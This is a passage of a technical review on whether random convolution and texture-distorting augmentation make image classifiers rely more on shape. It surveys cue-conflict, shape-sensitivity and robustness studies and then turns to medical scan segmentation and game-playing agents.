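Burgert and colleagues replace the conflict with a different question: how much accuracy does a network lose when one cue is mostly gone? They took 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, so parts such as an elephant's ear can survive, but the outline does not.
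- For local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar. It smooths fur or bark but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered by clicking on category names instead of icons. No one saw the same photograph twice. The score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

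| Observer | Without global shape (%) | Without local shape (%) | Without texture (%) | Without colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
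| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. Better training greatly reduced this dependence in the same network, probably because it was longer and used stronger augmentation. CLIP came closest to the human results.

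These figures make texture look less important than it probably is, because the alterations reduced texture much less than shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without removing it completely. Their two measures of texture were still at 55% and 49% of the original level after bilateral filtering, while their two measures of shape fell to 21% and 15% after shuffling the 6 × 6 grid.

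Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To test their effect, the team drew the edges from a shuffled image over the original photograph without moving any squares. With an 8 × 8 grid, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 54% on these images and 7% on shuffled ones. The false edges may explain almost half of the loss in accuracy, but they can't explain all of it. The control is imperfect because the added lines also interrupt real contours.

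The choice of photographs also matters. Most of the 800 were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average score was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. An ordinary network therefore lost more than a third of its accuracy when texture was partly removed. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spider's webs and stone walls, which all have distinctive repeated patterns.

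The results contradict the cue-conflict experiment less directly than the paper's title suggests. An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows both skin and outline, so a network may be able to recognise the animal from either one and still follow the skin when the two disagree. Burgert's test measures how well a network classifies images when texture is missing, as in a sketch, whereas the cue-conflict test measures how it classifies them when texture is misleading. A texture shortcut can cause failures in both situations.

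### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a test, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. It covers ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each class has 300 images. The shape images are white contours on a black background. The texture images are made of rearranged patches cut from inside the object, where there is no outline. People named the right class for 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

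The network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet labels for each image, and its score is 1 divided by the rank of the right label. A first place earns 1, a second place 1/2 and a hundredth place 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, *S*, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity, *T*. A ratio then gives its preference:

shape preference = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

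Texture preference is the remaining share, *T* / (*S* + *T*). By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has no clear preference. Kim and colleagues report a value of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. (The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.)

The value of 0.49 depends on how difficult the two sets of images are. If the team had drawn fainter contours, *S* would have been lower and the same network would have appeared to prefer texture. As with the cue-conflict test, differences between networks are therefore more informative than a single network's value. The two sensitivities can also show what caused a difference.

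The team compared 32 versions of ResNet-50, including five trained on images with distorted textures. As a group, these five had a higher shape preference than the ordinary network (*p* = 0.010; chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 100 tries).

Of the five, PRIME is the most similar to RandConv. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) describes randomly sampling filters, smooth spatial distortions and colour changes, applying them in various combinations and blending the results with the original image. Unlike RandConv, PRIME adds its random filter weights to a filter that leaves the image unchanged, so the output stays closer to the original.

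| ResNet-50 training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Cue-conflict shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2 |
| AugMix (mixtures of standard alterations) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 31.8 |
| PixMix (blends with artificial patterns) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 32.0 |
| OpticsAugment (blur like that of a faulty lens) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 26.5 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made by other networks) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 35.6 |
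| PRIME | 0.80 | 0.53 | 33.8 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 36.6 |

Shape sensitivity rose in all five, while texture sensitivity changed little and even increased slightly with PixMix. PRIME had the highest shape sensitivity and lost only 0.04 in texture sensitivity. Training that distorts textures can therefore improve the use of shape without destroying the use of texture. But white contours on black look nothing like photographs, so part of the rise in shape sensitivity may have occurred because a network trained on many strange images copes better with another strange kind.

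Kim and colleagues assumed from the start that distorting textures should raise shape preference, and they treated a result that matched this expectation as a sign that their test works, so the same result isn't strong independent evidence for the expectation. The result also depends on the choice of classes, since the difference was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.131) when they used classes without a distinctive shape or texture.

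Other tests give mixed results for the same five networks. The cue-conflict test showed a higher shape preference (*p* = 0.003), but when Kim and colleagues reran Burgert's test as a preference score, they found no significant change (*p* = 0.821). With only five networks, a test could easily miss a real effect.

### Large pretrained models

Kim and colleagues also tested three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three models from DINOv2, Meta's successor to DINO. They left the pretrained models unchanged and trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet. On the new test, all six models had a shape bias, with *p*-values of 0.002 or less. On the cue-conflict test, all three DINOv2 models again had a shape bias, but only one OpenCLIP model had a statistically significant one.

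These *p*-values measure how reliable a preference is, not how strong it is. They are still consistent with Burgert's finding that CLIP does nearly as well as people when texture is removed. Such models seem to prefer texture less, so random convolution may help them less. In both families, the more accurate models were better at using shape and texture alike, which is a reason not to assume that relying less on texture is a benefit in itself.

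### What does this mean for random convolution?

Neither Burgert's nor Kim's list of networks includes one trained with RandConv, so the evidence on how RandConv changes the use of shape and texture is indirect. Some of the rise in shape bias probably reflects better use of shape. PRIME, which also uses random filters, raised shape sensitivity far more than it lowered texture sensitivity. The AlexNet networks that Xu and colleagues tested for shape bias were also much better at recognising sketches, which contain little texture.

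Another part of the rise in shape bias may come from colour. The textures in the cue-conflict images keep the colours of the images they came from, so a network that has learned to ignore colour will give fewer texture answers even if it relies on patterns such as fur and bark as much as before. Hermann and colleagues found that colour distortion alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias by six points, and RandConv changes colours much more drastically. This part of the rise would mean less reliance on texture only if colour counts as texture, as it does for Xu and colleagues.

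The shape-bias figures also don't support Xu's stronger claim that RandConv directs a network towards global shape. A cue-conflict image contains both an object's outline and the form of its parts, and a network can give the shape answer by using either. Kim and colleagues found that performance on the shapes in these images correlated with performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, which suggests that networks mostly use the parts. RandConv does little to discourage this. Its largest filter is 7 pixels wide, while the squares in Burgert's local-shape test are about 37 pixels wide, so features such as an elephant's eye or the curve of its tusk usually survive the filter along with the outline.

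Kim's separate scores for shape and texture sensitivity could settle much of this. If RandConv teaches a network to use shape better, shape sensitivity should rise while texture sensitivity stays about the same, as with PRIME. If it only makes textures harder to use, texture sensitivity should fall and shape sensitivity should not rise. Training one network with filters of size 1 and another with the full range of sizes would separate the effects of colour and fine texture.

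## Does greater reliance on shape explain the gain in robustness?

Greater reliance on shape probably explains part of the gain on sketches, but it doesn't explain robustness to noise and blur. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks trained on stylised images become more robust because they use shape, and random convolution usually gets the same explanation. The idea is still common. For example, *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) refers to many studies that link a high shape bias to better results on unfamiliar images.

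A rival explanation is that varied training images make a network more robust whichever cues it uses. A network trained on elephants in thousands of odd colourings may learn to classify odd images in general, and its shape bias may rise only as a side effect. This effect is hard to separate from that of greater reliance on shape because texture randomisation both makes images more varied and makes texture less informative.

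### Edge maps against stylised images

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated the two by training ResNet-18 on images that differ in how much shape, texture and variety they contain. They used 25,784 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and made four altered versions:

- Edge maps: black-and-white outlines drawn by an edge-detecting network, with no colour or surface texture.
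- Stylised images: the photographs repainted in the style of paintings.
- Stylised edges: the edge maps repainted in the same way.
- Blend: an equal mix of photographs and stylised edges, which keeps the natural texture at half strength.

Each network trained first on one altered version, then on that version and ordinary photographs. Another network trained first on edge maps, then on stylised images and photographs. All the networks classified about 87% of ordinary photographs correctly. The table shows how they classified 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy under the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

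| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised images | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Stylised edges | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised images | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but lowered average accuracy on corrupted photographs. Accuracy still rose from 61.3% to 67.8% on speckle noise, but it fell from 66.6% to 61.0% on frost and from 78.5% to 70.9% on pixelation. The blend was the most robust, although it had the lowest shape bias of all the altered versions. Mummadi's team concluded that varied styles produce the robustness and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

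The study ranks the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the stylised one because it gave more shape answers. It also gave more texture answers, which makes it less shape-biased by the usual ratio. By either measure, it is far more shape-biased than the ordinary network but no more robust on average, so the main conclusion holds.

The edge-map and stylised-image networks were not trained in quite the same way. In the second stage, the team gave edge maps only 1% of the normal weight because they would have harmed accuracy on photographs, while stylised images kept their full weight. The edge-map network's second stage was therefore almost ordinary training, which may have reduced its robustness. But the network trained on stylised edges used the same low weight and still scored ten points higher than the edge-map network.

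The experiments on other networks confirm that edge maps don't help on average, but not that the blend is best:

| Network | Photographs only (%) | Edge maps (%) | Stylised images (%) | Blend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different normalisation | 57.8 | 50.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 70.0 |

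The blend only matches stylised images in robustness or falls slightly short, but it produces 23% to 40% fewer shape answers, which is still hard to explain if shape bias causes the robustness. On 200 classes, training on edge maps before stylised images, rather than on stylised images alone, raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 but lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs from 52.4% to 47.7%.

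A control on two of these networks shows that most of the gain depended on the styles. When Mummadi and colleagues blended photographs with plain edge maps, DenseNet-121 scored 65.0% and MobileNetV2 60.3%, only two to four points above ordinary training. With stylised edges, the gains were 16.3 and 13.5 points. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings.

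These results show that more shape bias does not always mean more robustness. A network may still need some increase in shape bias to become robust, since every robust network in the study had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one.

### Features that an ordinary network already has

Mummadi's team also tested whether an ordinary network lacks robust features or has them but makes little use of them. The network's normalisation layers standardise each channel of features, multiply it by a learned factor and add a learned shift. The team retrained only these factors and shifts, separately for each kind of altered image, and kept all the network's filters fixed.

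| Test of the ordinary ResNet-18 | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on speckle noise (%) | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Accuracy on Gaussian blur (%) | 43.0 | 77.3 |
| Accuracy on frost (%) | 66.6 | 81.0 |
| Accuracy on pixelation (%) | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Accuracy on stylised images (%) | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images | 63 | 130 |
| Texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images | 39 | 13 |

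For the last three rows, the network was retuned on stylised images, after which it gave twice as many shape answers, although none of its filters had changed. This most likely means that the ordinary network had already learned to detect shapes but gave them little weight. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) similarly describes work on retraining a network's last layer, in which the learned features and the classifier built on them can play different roles.

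The retuning is not a practical defence, because the network was trained on the same type of corruption it was tested on. It is also not conclusive evidence about the original features. Changing the factors in one layer changes the input to every later filter, so the network may have combined old filters into new features instead of only amplifying existing ones.

### Same network, different training

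*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports networks that gained robustness without a higher shape bias. The study compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper ran all the tests on one system because published scores often come from slightly different image preparation. ImageNet-C accuracy here is the average over 19 corruptions.

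| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| Modern recipe (timm B1K) | 19 | 79.2 | 51.6 | 31.2 |
| PRIME | 32 | 76.9 | 55.3 | 29.8 |
| Added noise | 51 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 20.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 32.6 |
| Strong adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 30.1 |

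The modern recipe gained more than ten points on corrupted photographs and seven on sketches, but its shape bias was slightly lower than the ordinary network's. Training with added noise and training with DeepAugment and AugMix produced almost the same shape bias, but the two networks differed by 15 points on corrupted photographs and nearly 13 on sketches. PRIME, the method in the table most like RandConv, greatly improved robustness but raised shape bias only modestly.

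Across all 48 networks, higher shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Adversarially trained networks were most accurate on sketches and other renditions when their shape bias was around 50%, and less accurate when it was higher. Among the remaining networks, Gavrikov and Keuper found only one significant correlation with shape bias, a moderate one with accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylised photographs combined. The stylised photographs probably strengthen this correlation, because networks trained on stylised images score about 91% on them, compared with 37% for the ordinary network, and the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias are also made by style transfer.

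Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found a similar split between style and noise. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations in turn and tested it on 17 sets of altered images. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the five sets with a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but fell on the twelve with noise, blur and similar damage. One of the five style sets is the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, so part of the positive trend is built in, but this doesn't affect the negative trend for noise.

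Some of the augmentations that Golpayegani and colleagues found useful have no obvious connection with shape or texture. Shifting images sideways raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style sets and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise sets, which they explain by the fact that ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the centre. The augmented networks also had twice as many training images as the ordinary one, so longer training may account for some of the gain.

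### Using both cues well

A network can raise its shape bias simply by getting worse at texture. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, therefore measured how well 43 pretrained classifiers use each cue by itself. For shape, they smoothed away the texture but kept strong edges. For texture, they divided the photograph into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same photograph. Their combined score is

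*R* = (*Q*ₛ + *Q*ₜ) / (2*Q*ₒ)

where *Q*ₛ is accuracy on the shape images, *Q*ₜ on the texture images and *Q*ₒ on the originals. A ResNet-101 with accuracies of 0.326, 0.848 and 0.989 scores 0.59.

This score ranked the networks in nearly the same order as their robustness to changes such as noise, blur and reduced contrast, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical order). The correlation was 0.89 for accuracy on the shape images alone and 0.79 for cue-conflict shape bias. For instance, a large ConvNeXt had a lower shape bias than one version of CLIP (0.35 compared with 0.56) but kept more of its accuracy on damaged images (78% compared with 70%). The ConvNeXt was better at recognising both the shape and the texture images.

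The correlation of 0.95 is partly to be expected, because smoothing and scrambling a photograph also damage it. The networks also differ in size, design and training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of shape. The result did not carry over to segmentation, where Heinert and colleagues found that their own measure of shape bias predicted robustness better than the combined score did. Their measure had correlations of up to 0.81 and 0.75 on two datasets, compared with at most 0.57 for the combined score on each.

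### When the damage affects shape

Some corruptions damage outlines more than textures, and relying on shape should be a disadvantage against these. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, using 64 animal and 64 artefact classes from ImageNet. They trained one ResNet-50 with half of its images replaced by edge maps or similar shape maps, and another with half of its images cut into squares that were then shuffled, which keeps texture but breaks up the outline.

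| Corruption | Shape-biased network (%) | Texture-biased network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Pixelation | 55.7 | 47.2 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

The shape-biased network did better on average, which supports the usual explanation, but the texture-biased one did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, though its lead on defocus blur was negligible. The comparison didn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show whether either kind of training improved robustness.

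Another of their experiments suggests that using a variety of alterations improves robustness. They split the alterations used by AugMix into those that change colour and contrast and those that move, slant or rotate the image. Average accuracy on corrupted photographs was 58.1% with the colour changes, 55.4% with the spatial changes and 61.5% with both. On motion blur, accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with the spatial changes than with the colour changes.

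Qiu and colleagues also found that the more useful cue depends on the object. Networks that saw only texture classified 74% of the animals correctly, compared with 69% for networks that saw only shape. For artefacts, the shape-only networks did better, with 71% correct compared with 62%. Corruption lowered all these figures, but the texture-only networks remained slightly more accurate on animals. This may help explain why RandConv lost almost ten points on the animal photographs of Living17.

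### Why sketches may be different

Most of the evidence against the shape explanation concerns noise, blur and similar corruptions, whereas random convolution improves accuracy most on sketches. A network that classifies a line drawing correctly must be using its contours. Edge maps test this ability directly. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 recognised only 18.5% of edge maps, while one trained on stylised images recognised 48.6% despite never having trained on edge maps. A third network, which had trained on them, recognised 77.9%.

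*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) goes further by testing the same networks on both sketches and noise. It used distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the correct labels and partly by copying a teacher's predictions. The students were all ResNet-34 networks that saw ordinary photographs, but one teacher had learned only from edge maps, another from the differences between two greyscale views of the same photograph, and a third from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and therefore responds strongly to edges.

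| Teacher's material | Change on ImageNet-Sketch (points) | Change in resistance to fine noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge maps | +4.2 | −5.9 |
| Differences between two views | −3.2 | +18.9 |
| Event-camera recordings | +4.4 | +17.4 |

The ordinary network scored 23.7% on the sketches and lost 29.6 points of accuracy under fine noise. Learning from edges made it better at recognising sketches but more vulnerable to noise, while learning from differences had the opposite effects. Robustness to sketches and to noise are therefore separate abilities, and we can't use evidence about noise to refute the claim that shape helps on sketches.

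The event-camera student improved on both, but it was not more robust in general. It performed well on JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, and badly on severe pixelation and elastic distortion, which break up edges. Its lead over the ordinary network on sketches fell from 4.4 to 2.0 points when Kihara and colleagues trained both for longer with stronger augmentation. General variety in the training images thus seems to provide some of the same benefit.

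Even on sketches, shape bias is a poor predictor of how much a network gains. The edge-map teacher's student had a shape bias of 27%, barely above the ordinary 21%, yet it gained almost as much on sketches as the event-camera student, whose shape bias was 37.5%. Problems with the cue-conflict test, such as those raised by Kim and colleagues, may explain part of this mismatch. A network can also learn to use contours better and still classify by texture when the two conflict.

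Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison can be read as evidence for or against shape bias as the explanation. On sketches, the modern recipe scored 31.2%, slightly above the 30.1% from training only on stylised images, with a quarter of the shape bias. But stylised training greatly reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The stylised network kept half of its ImageNet accuracy on sketches, compared with 39% for the modern recipe and 32% for ordinary training. Stylised training therefore narrowed the gap between photographs and sketches the most.

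Supporters of the shape explanation can also argue that existing methods don't make networks rely on shape enough. *Shift from Texture-Bias to Shape-Bias* claims that disturbing textures usually fails to make a network truly shape-biased because the shapes in the training images are not diverse enough. Its method generates new shapes by deforming edges. If the claim is right, a network needs varied images to learn shape well, and the two explanations are less opposed than they appear.

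### An experiment that would decide

RandConv is missing from the comparisons by Mummadi, Gavrikov and Qiu, so the explanation of its gains remains open. An experiment modelled on Mummadi's could settle much of it by training the same network on four kinds of image, each mixed with ordinary photographs:

| Altered training images | Outline kept? | Varied colour and texture? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with random filters (RandConv) | Yes | Yes |
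| Photographs with random filters, then cut into small squares and shuffled | No | Yes |
| Plain edge maps | Yes | No |
| Edge maps with random filters | Yes | Partly, since they have no natural texture to vary |

All four networks would need the same starting weights, number of training steps and weight on the altered images. If RandConv works by making the network rely more on shape, plain edge maps should produce most of its gain and the shuffled photographs very little. If it works by making the training images more varied, the shuffled photographs should produce most of the gain. The answer may well differ between sketches and corruptions, so the results for each should be reported separately, as should the scores for shape and texture sensitivity.

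Shuffled squares still contain short pieces of contour, so a gain from them would not fully rule out local shape as the cause. Edge maps look like sketches, so a network trained on them might do well on drawings because drawings look familiar. Testing on solid silhouettes as well would help, because they have an outline but no surface texture and don't look like line drawings.

An experiment that needs less compute would retune only the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on randomly filtered photographs. If this produced most of RandConv's gain on sketches, random convolution would probably rely on shape features that the network already had.

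## Does it work on medical scans and in simulated worlds?

Random convolution works well on medical scans when a network trained on one type of scan is applied to another. It also helps game-playing programs when the scenery changes, but it often lowers their scores in games where new levels differ mainly in layout. This evidence applies only indirectly to image classifiers, because the medical task is usually segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to an organ) and game-playing programs choose actions instead of labels.

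### Why scans suit the method

Computed tomography (CT) measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, while magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures how tissue responds to magnetic fields and radio waves. The liver therefore has a different brightness in the two scans but the same shape and position. Experts have to outline organs by hand to create training data, so a network trained on CT scans that also worked on MRI would save a lot of labelling.

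*SynthSeg* takes this idea to an extreme by training a network only on artificial brain scans. A program generates these scans from maps of the brain's regions, giving each scan random contrast and resolution. The network can then segment real scans of six types, including CT, so natural surface texture is evidently not necessary for finding the regions of a brain.

RandConv's single filter is less flexible on scans than on photographs, because a scan has only one brightness channel. In a large uniform area, the filter only multiplies the brightness by a random number. A tissue halfway in brightness between two others therefore stays halfway between them, whereas a change from CT to MRI can put the three in a different order. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* found the single linear filter too simple for real differences between scans,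 and its method, CSDG, uses a small stack of random layers instead.

### From CT to MRI and between brain scans

Scholz, Erdur and colleagues tested random convolution in *Random Convolutions for Domain Generalization of Deep Learning-based Medical Image Segmentation Models*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. For the abdomen, they used 361 CT scans from one collection, and 298 CT and 59 MRI scans from another. For the brain, they used 504 T1-weighted MRI scans from two hospitals, and 146 pairs of T1- and T2-weighted scans from a third site. Fluid is dark in T1-weighted scans and bright in T2-weighted ones.

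They measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

Here *A* is the set of pixels that the network marked, *B* is the set that the expert marked, and the numerator counts the pixels they share. If both mark 100 pixels and 85 of them are the same, the score is 85%. For each task, the table compares an existing program (TotalSegmentator for the abdomen, deepAtropos for the brain) with a U-Net, a common segmentation network, trained with random convolution.

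| Test scans | U-Net with random convolution (%) | Existing program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, as in training | 93 | 95 |
| Abdominal MRI | 93 | 85 |
| T1-weighted brain MRI, as in training | 83 | 79 |
| T2-weighted brain MRI | 52 | 33 |

The U-Net did as well on abdominal MRI as on CT, but its score fell by 31 points on T2-weighted brain scans, possibly because the liver has a simple outline, while the brain's grey and white matter are folded into each other and differ mainly in brightness.

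The two existing programs have their own networks and training data, so their scores can't show how much of the lead comes from the random filters. But Scholz and colleagues conclude that their networks generalised better when trained with random convolution than without it. They also found a trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar scans, which depended on how often they altered the training scans and on the filter settings.

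### A separate random network for each organ

Thaler, Urschler and colleagues give a direct comparison with and without random convolution in *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization*, from December 2025. Their basic augmentation works as follows:

1. Pass the scan through four random convolution layers in a row, drawing a filter size of 1 or 3 for each layer.
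2. After each layer, apply a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by 0.1.
3. Blend the result with the original scan in a random proportion.
4. Rescale the blend so that its squared brightness values have the same sum as those of the original.

The leaky ReLU allows changes that no single linear filter can make. Suppose three tissues have the values −0.6, 0.2 and 0.6. One channel applies the leaky ReLU to each value, another applies it to the negated value, and the next layer adds the two channels. The results are 0.54, 0.18 and 0.54, so the tissues that were darkest and brightest are now equally bright, and the middle one is the darkest.

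Areas of equal brightness still look alike after filtering, which is a problem for heart scans. In an MRI scan that Thaler and colleagues show, the left and right ventricles look alike and the heart muscle looks different. In their CT scan, the right ventricle looks like the muscle and the left ventricle looks different. Applying the same filters to the whole scan can't turn the MRI pattern into the CT pattern.

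Semantic-aware random convolution solves this by drawing a separate random network for each labelled region. The left ventricle might become brighter while the right one becomes darker, even if they started out equally bright. The method then combines the regions into one scan, blurring slightly where they meet. Without the blur, an artificial edge would appear around every organ, and the model being trained could learn to rely on it. The method needs the experts' outlines, so it works only during training.

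A second technique, source matching, adjusts each new scan before it enters the network. If a point is brighter than 70% of the new scan, source matching gives it the brightness that exceeds 70% of a typical training scan. The table shows Dice scores for different combinations of the two techniques. Every row also includes ordinary shifts, rotations, distortions and small brightness changes.

| Training and testing | Abdomen, CT to MRI (%) | Abdomen, MRI to CT (%) | Heart, CT to MRI (%) | Heart, MRI to CT (%) |
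|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation only | 8.3 | 5.6 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| Source matching | 58.0 | 51.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Random convolution of the whole scan | 85.4 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Semantic-aware, sharp borders | 65.3 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Semantic-aware, blurred borders | 88.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| Whole scan, with source matching | 85.1 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| Semantic-aware, blurred, with source matching | 89.5 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

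(The two heart scores for source matching alone also have identical standard deviations, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Plain random convolution produced most of the improvement. Treating each organ separately raised the score by one to three points in three of the four tests and lowered it by nearly two in the fourth. In the abdomen, sharp borders lowered the score by 14 to 23 points compared with blurred ones.

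The 77-point gain from CT to MRI is larger than random convolution usually achieves, because the baseline is unusually weak. Thaler and colleagues divide CT values by 2,048, which probably leaves the soft organs close together near zero, while they stretch MRI values over most of the range from −1 to 1. A network trained on such CT scans would receive very different values from MRI. Source matching, which corrects this mismatch, raised the score to 58% without any random filters.

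The gains look more modest in scores that the team collected from earlier papers. From CT to MRI, RandConv's single filter scored 80.7%, barely more than the 80.1% from Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training scans. From MRI to CT, RandConv scored 76.6% and Cutout 70.5%. CSDG's stacked layers scored 86.3% and 80.4% respectively, so the extra layers seem to help on scans.

Random filters may not be essential, however. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Single-source Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the brightness of each labelled region with a random curve. This method beat CSDG by an average of 2.49 points in the two abdominal tests. Thaler and colleagues reran both methods on 14 combinations of training and test scans and found no significant difference between the two, though Thaler's own full method beat both. As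 with the digits, much of the benefit on scans seems to come from changing brightness, and fine texture seems to matter less.

The worst remaining errors mostly involved organs whose shape appeared to be altered by disease, such as an enlarged spleen or a widened right ventricle. Random filters do not create such shapes. The networks in these experiments were also trained on outlines, which directly encouraged them to use shape. Training a classifier only on the labels "healthy" and "diseased" encourages this less, and for some diseases the texture is itself the evidence.

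### Game agents and new scenery

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Lee and colleagues placed a random convolution layer in front of the agent's network and redrew the layer's weights at every training iteration. They first tested this on CoinRun, a game in which a character must pass obstacles and pits to reach a coin. They trained all the agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on one level with one background, then tested them on the same level with new backgrounds.

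| Training method | Success with the training background (%) | Success with new backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 34.6 |
| Greyscale | 100 | 26.9 |
| Coloured boxes pasted over the scene | 100 | 41.9 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Random layer and consistency penalty | 100 | 78.1 |

The background doesn't affect how the game works, yet the ordinary agent failed about two thirds of the time when the background changed. The random layer more than doubled the agent's success rate, and the consistency penalty added little. In a harder version, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and then played 1,000 levels with the other half. Their success rate was 58.7% with the random layer and 39.8% with pasted boxes.

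Putting the random layer deeper in the network reduced success on new themes. This suggests that the benefit comes from varying simple local features, such as colours and edges, before the network combines them.

Lee and colleagues also compared random convolution with domain randomisation in a simulator. The scores below are average rewards in unfamiliar scenery.

| Task | Ordinary training, one scene | Domain randomisation | Random convolution, one scene |
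|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a 3D maze | 55.4 | 218.3 (16 scenes) | 358.2 |
| Lifting a block with a simulated robot arm | 59.2 | 168.8 (25 scenes) | 356.8 |

Random convolution did better than domain randomisation in both comparisons, but 16 or 25 scenes is a weak version of domain randomisation, since Tobin and colleagues' networks needed 1,000 textures. The robot result for domain randomisation also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 155.8 over three runs.

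### Where random convolution hurts agents

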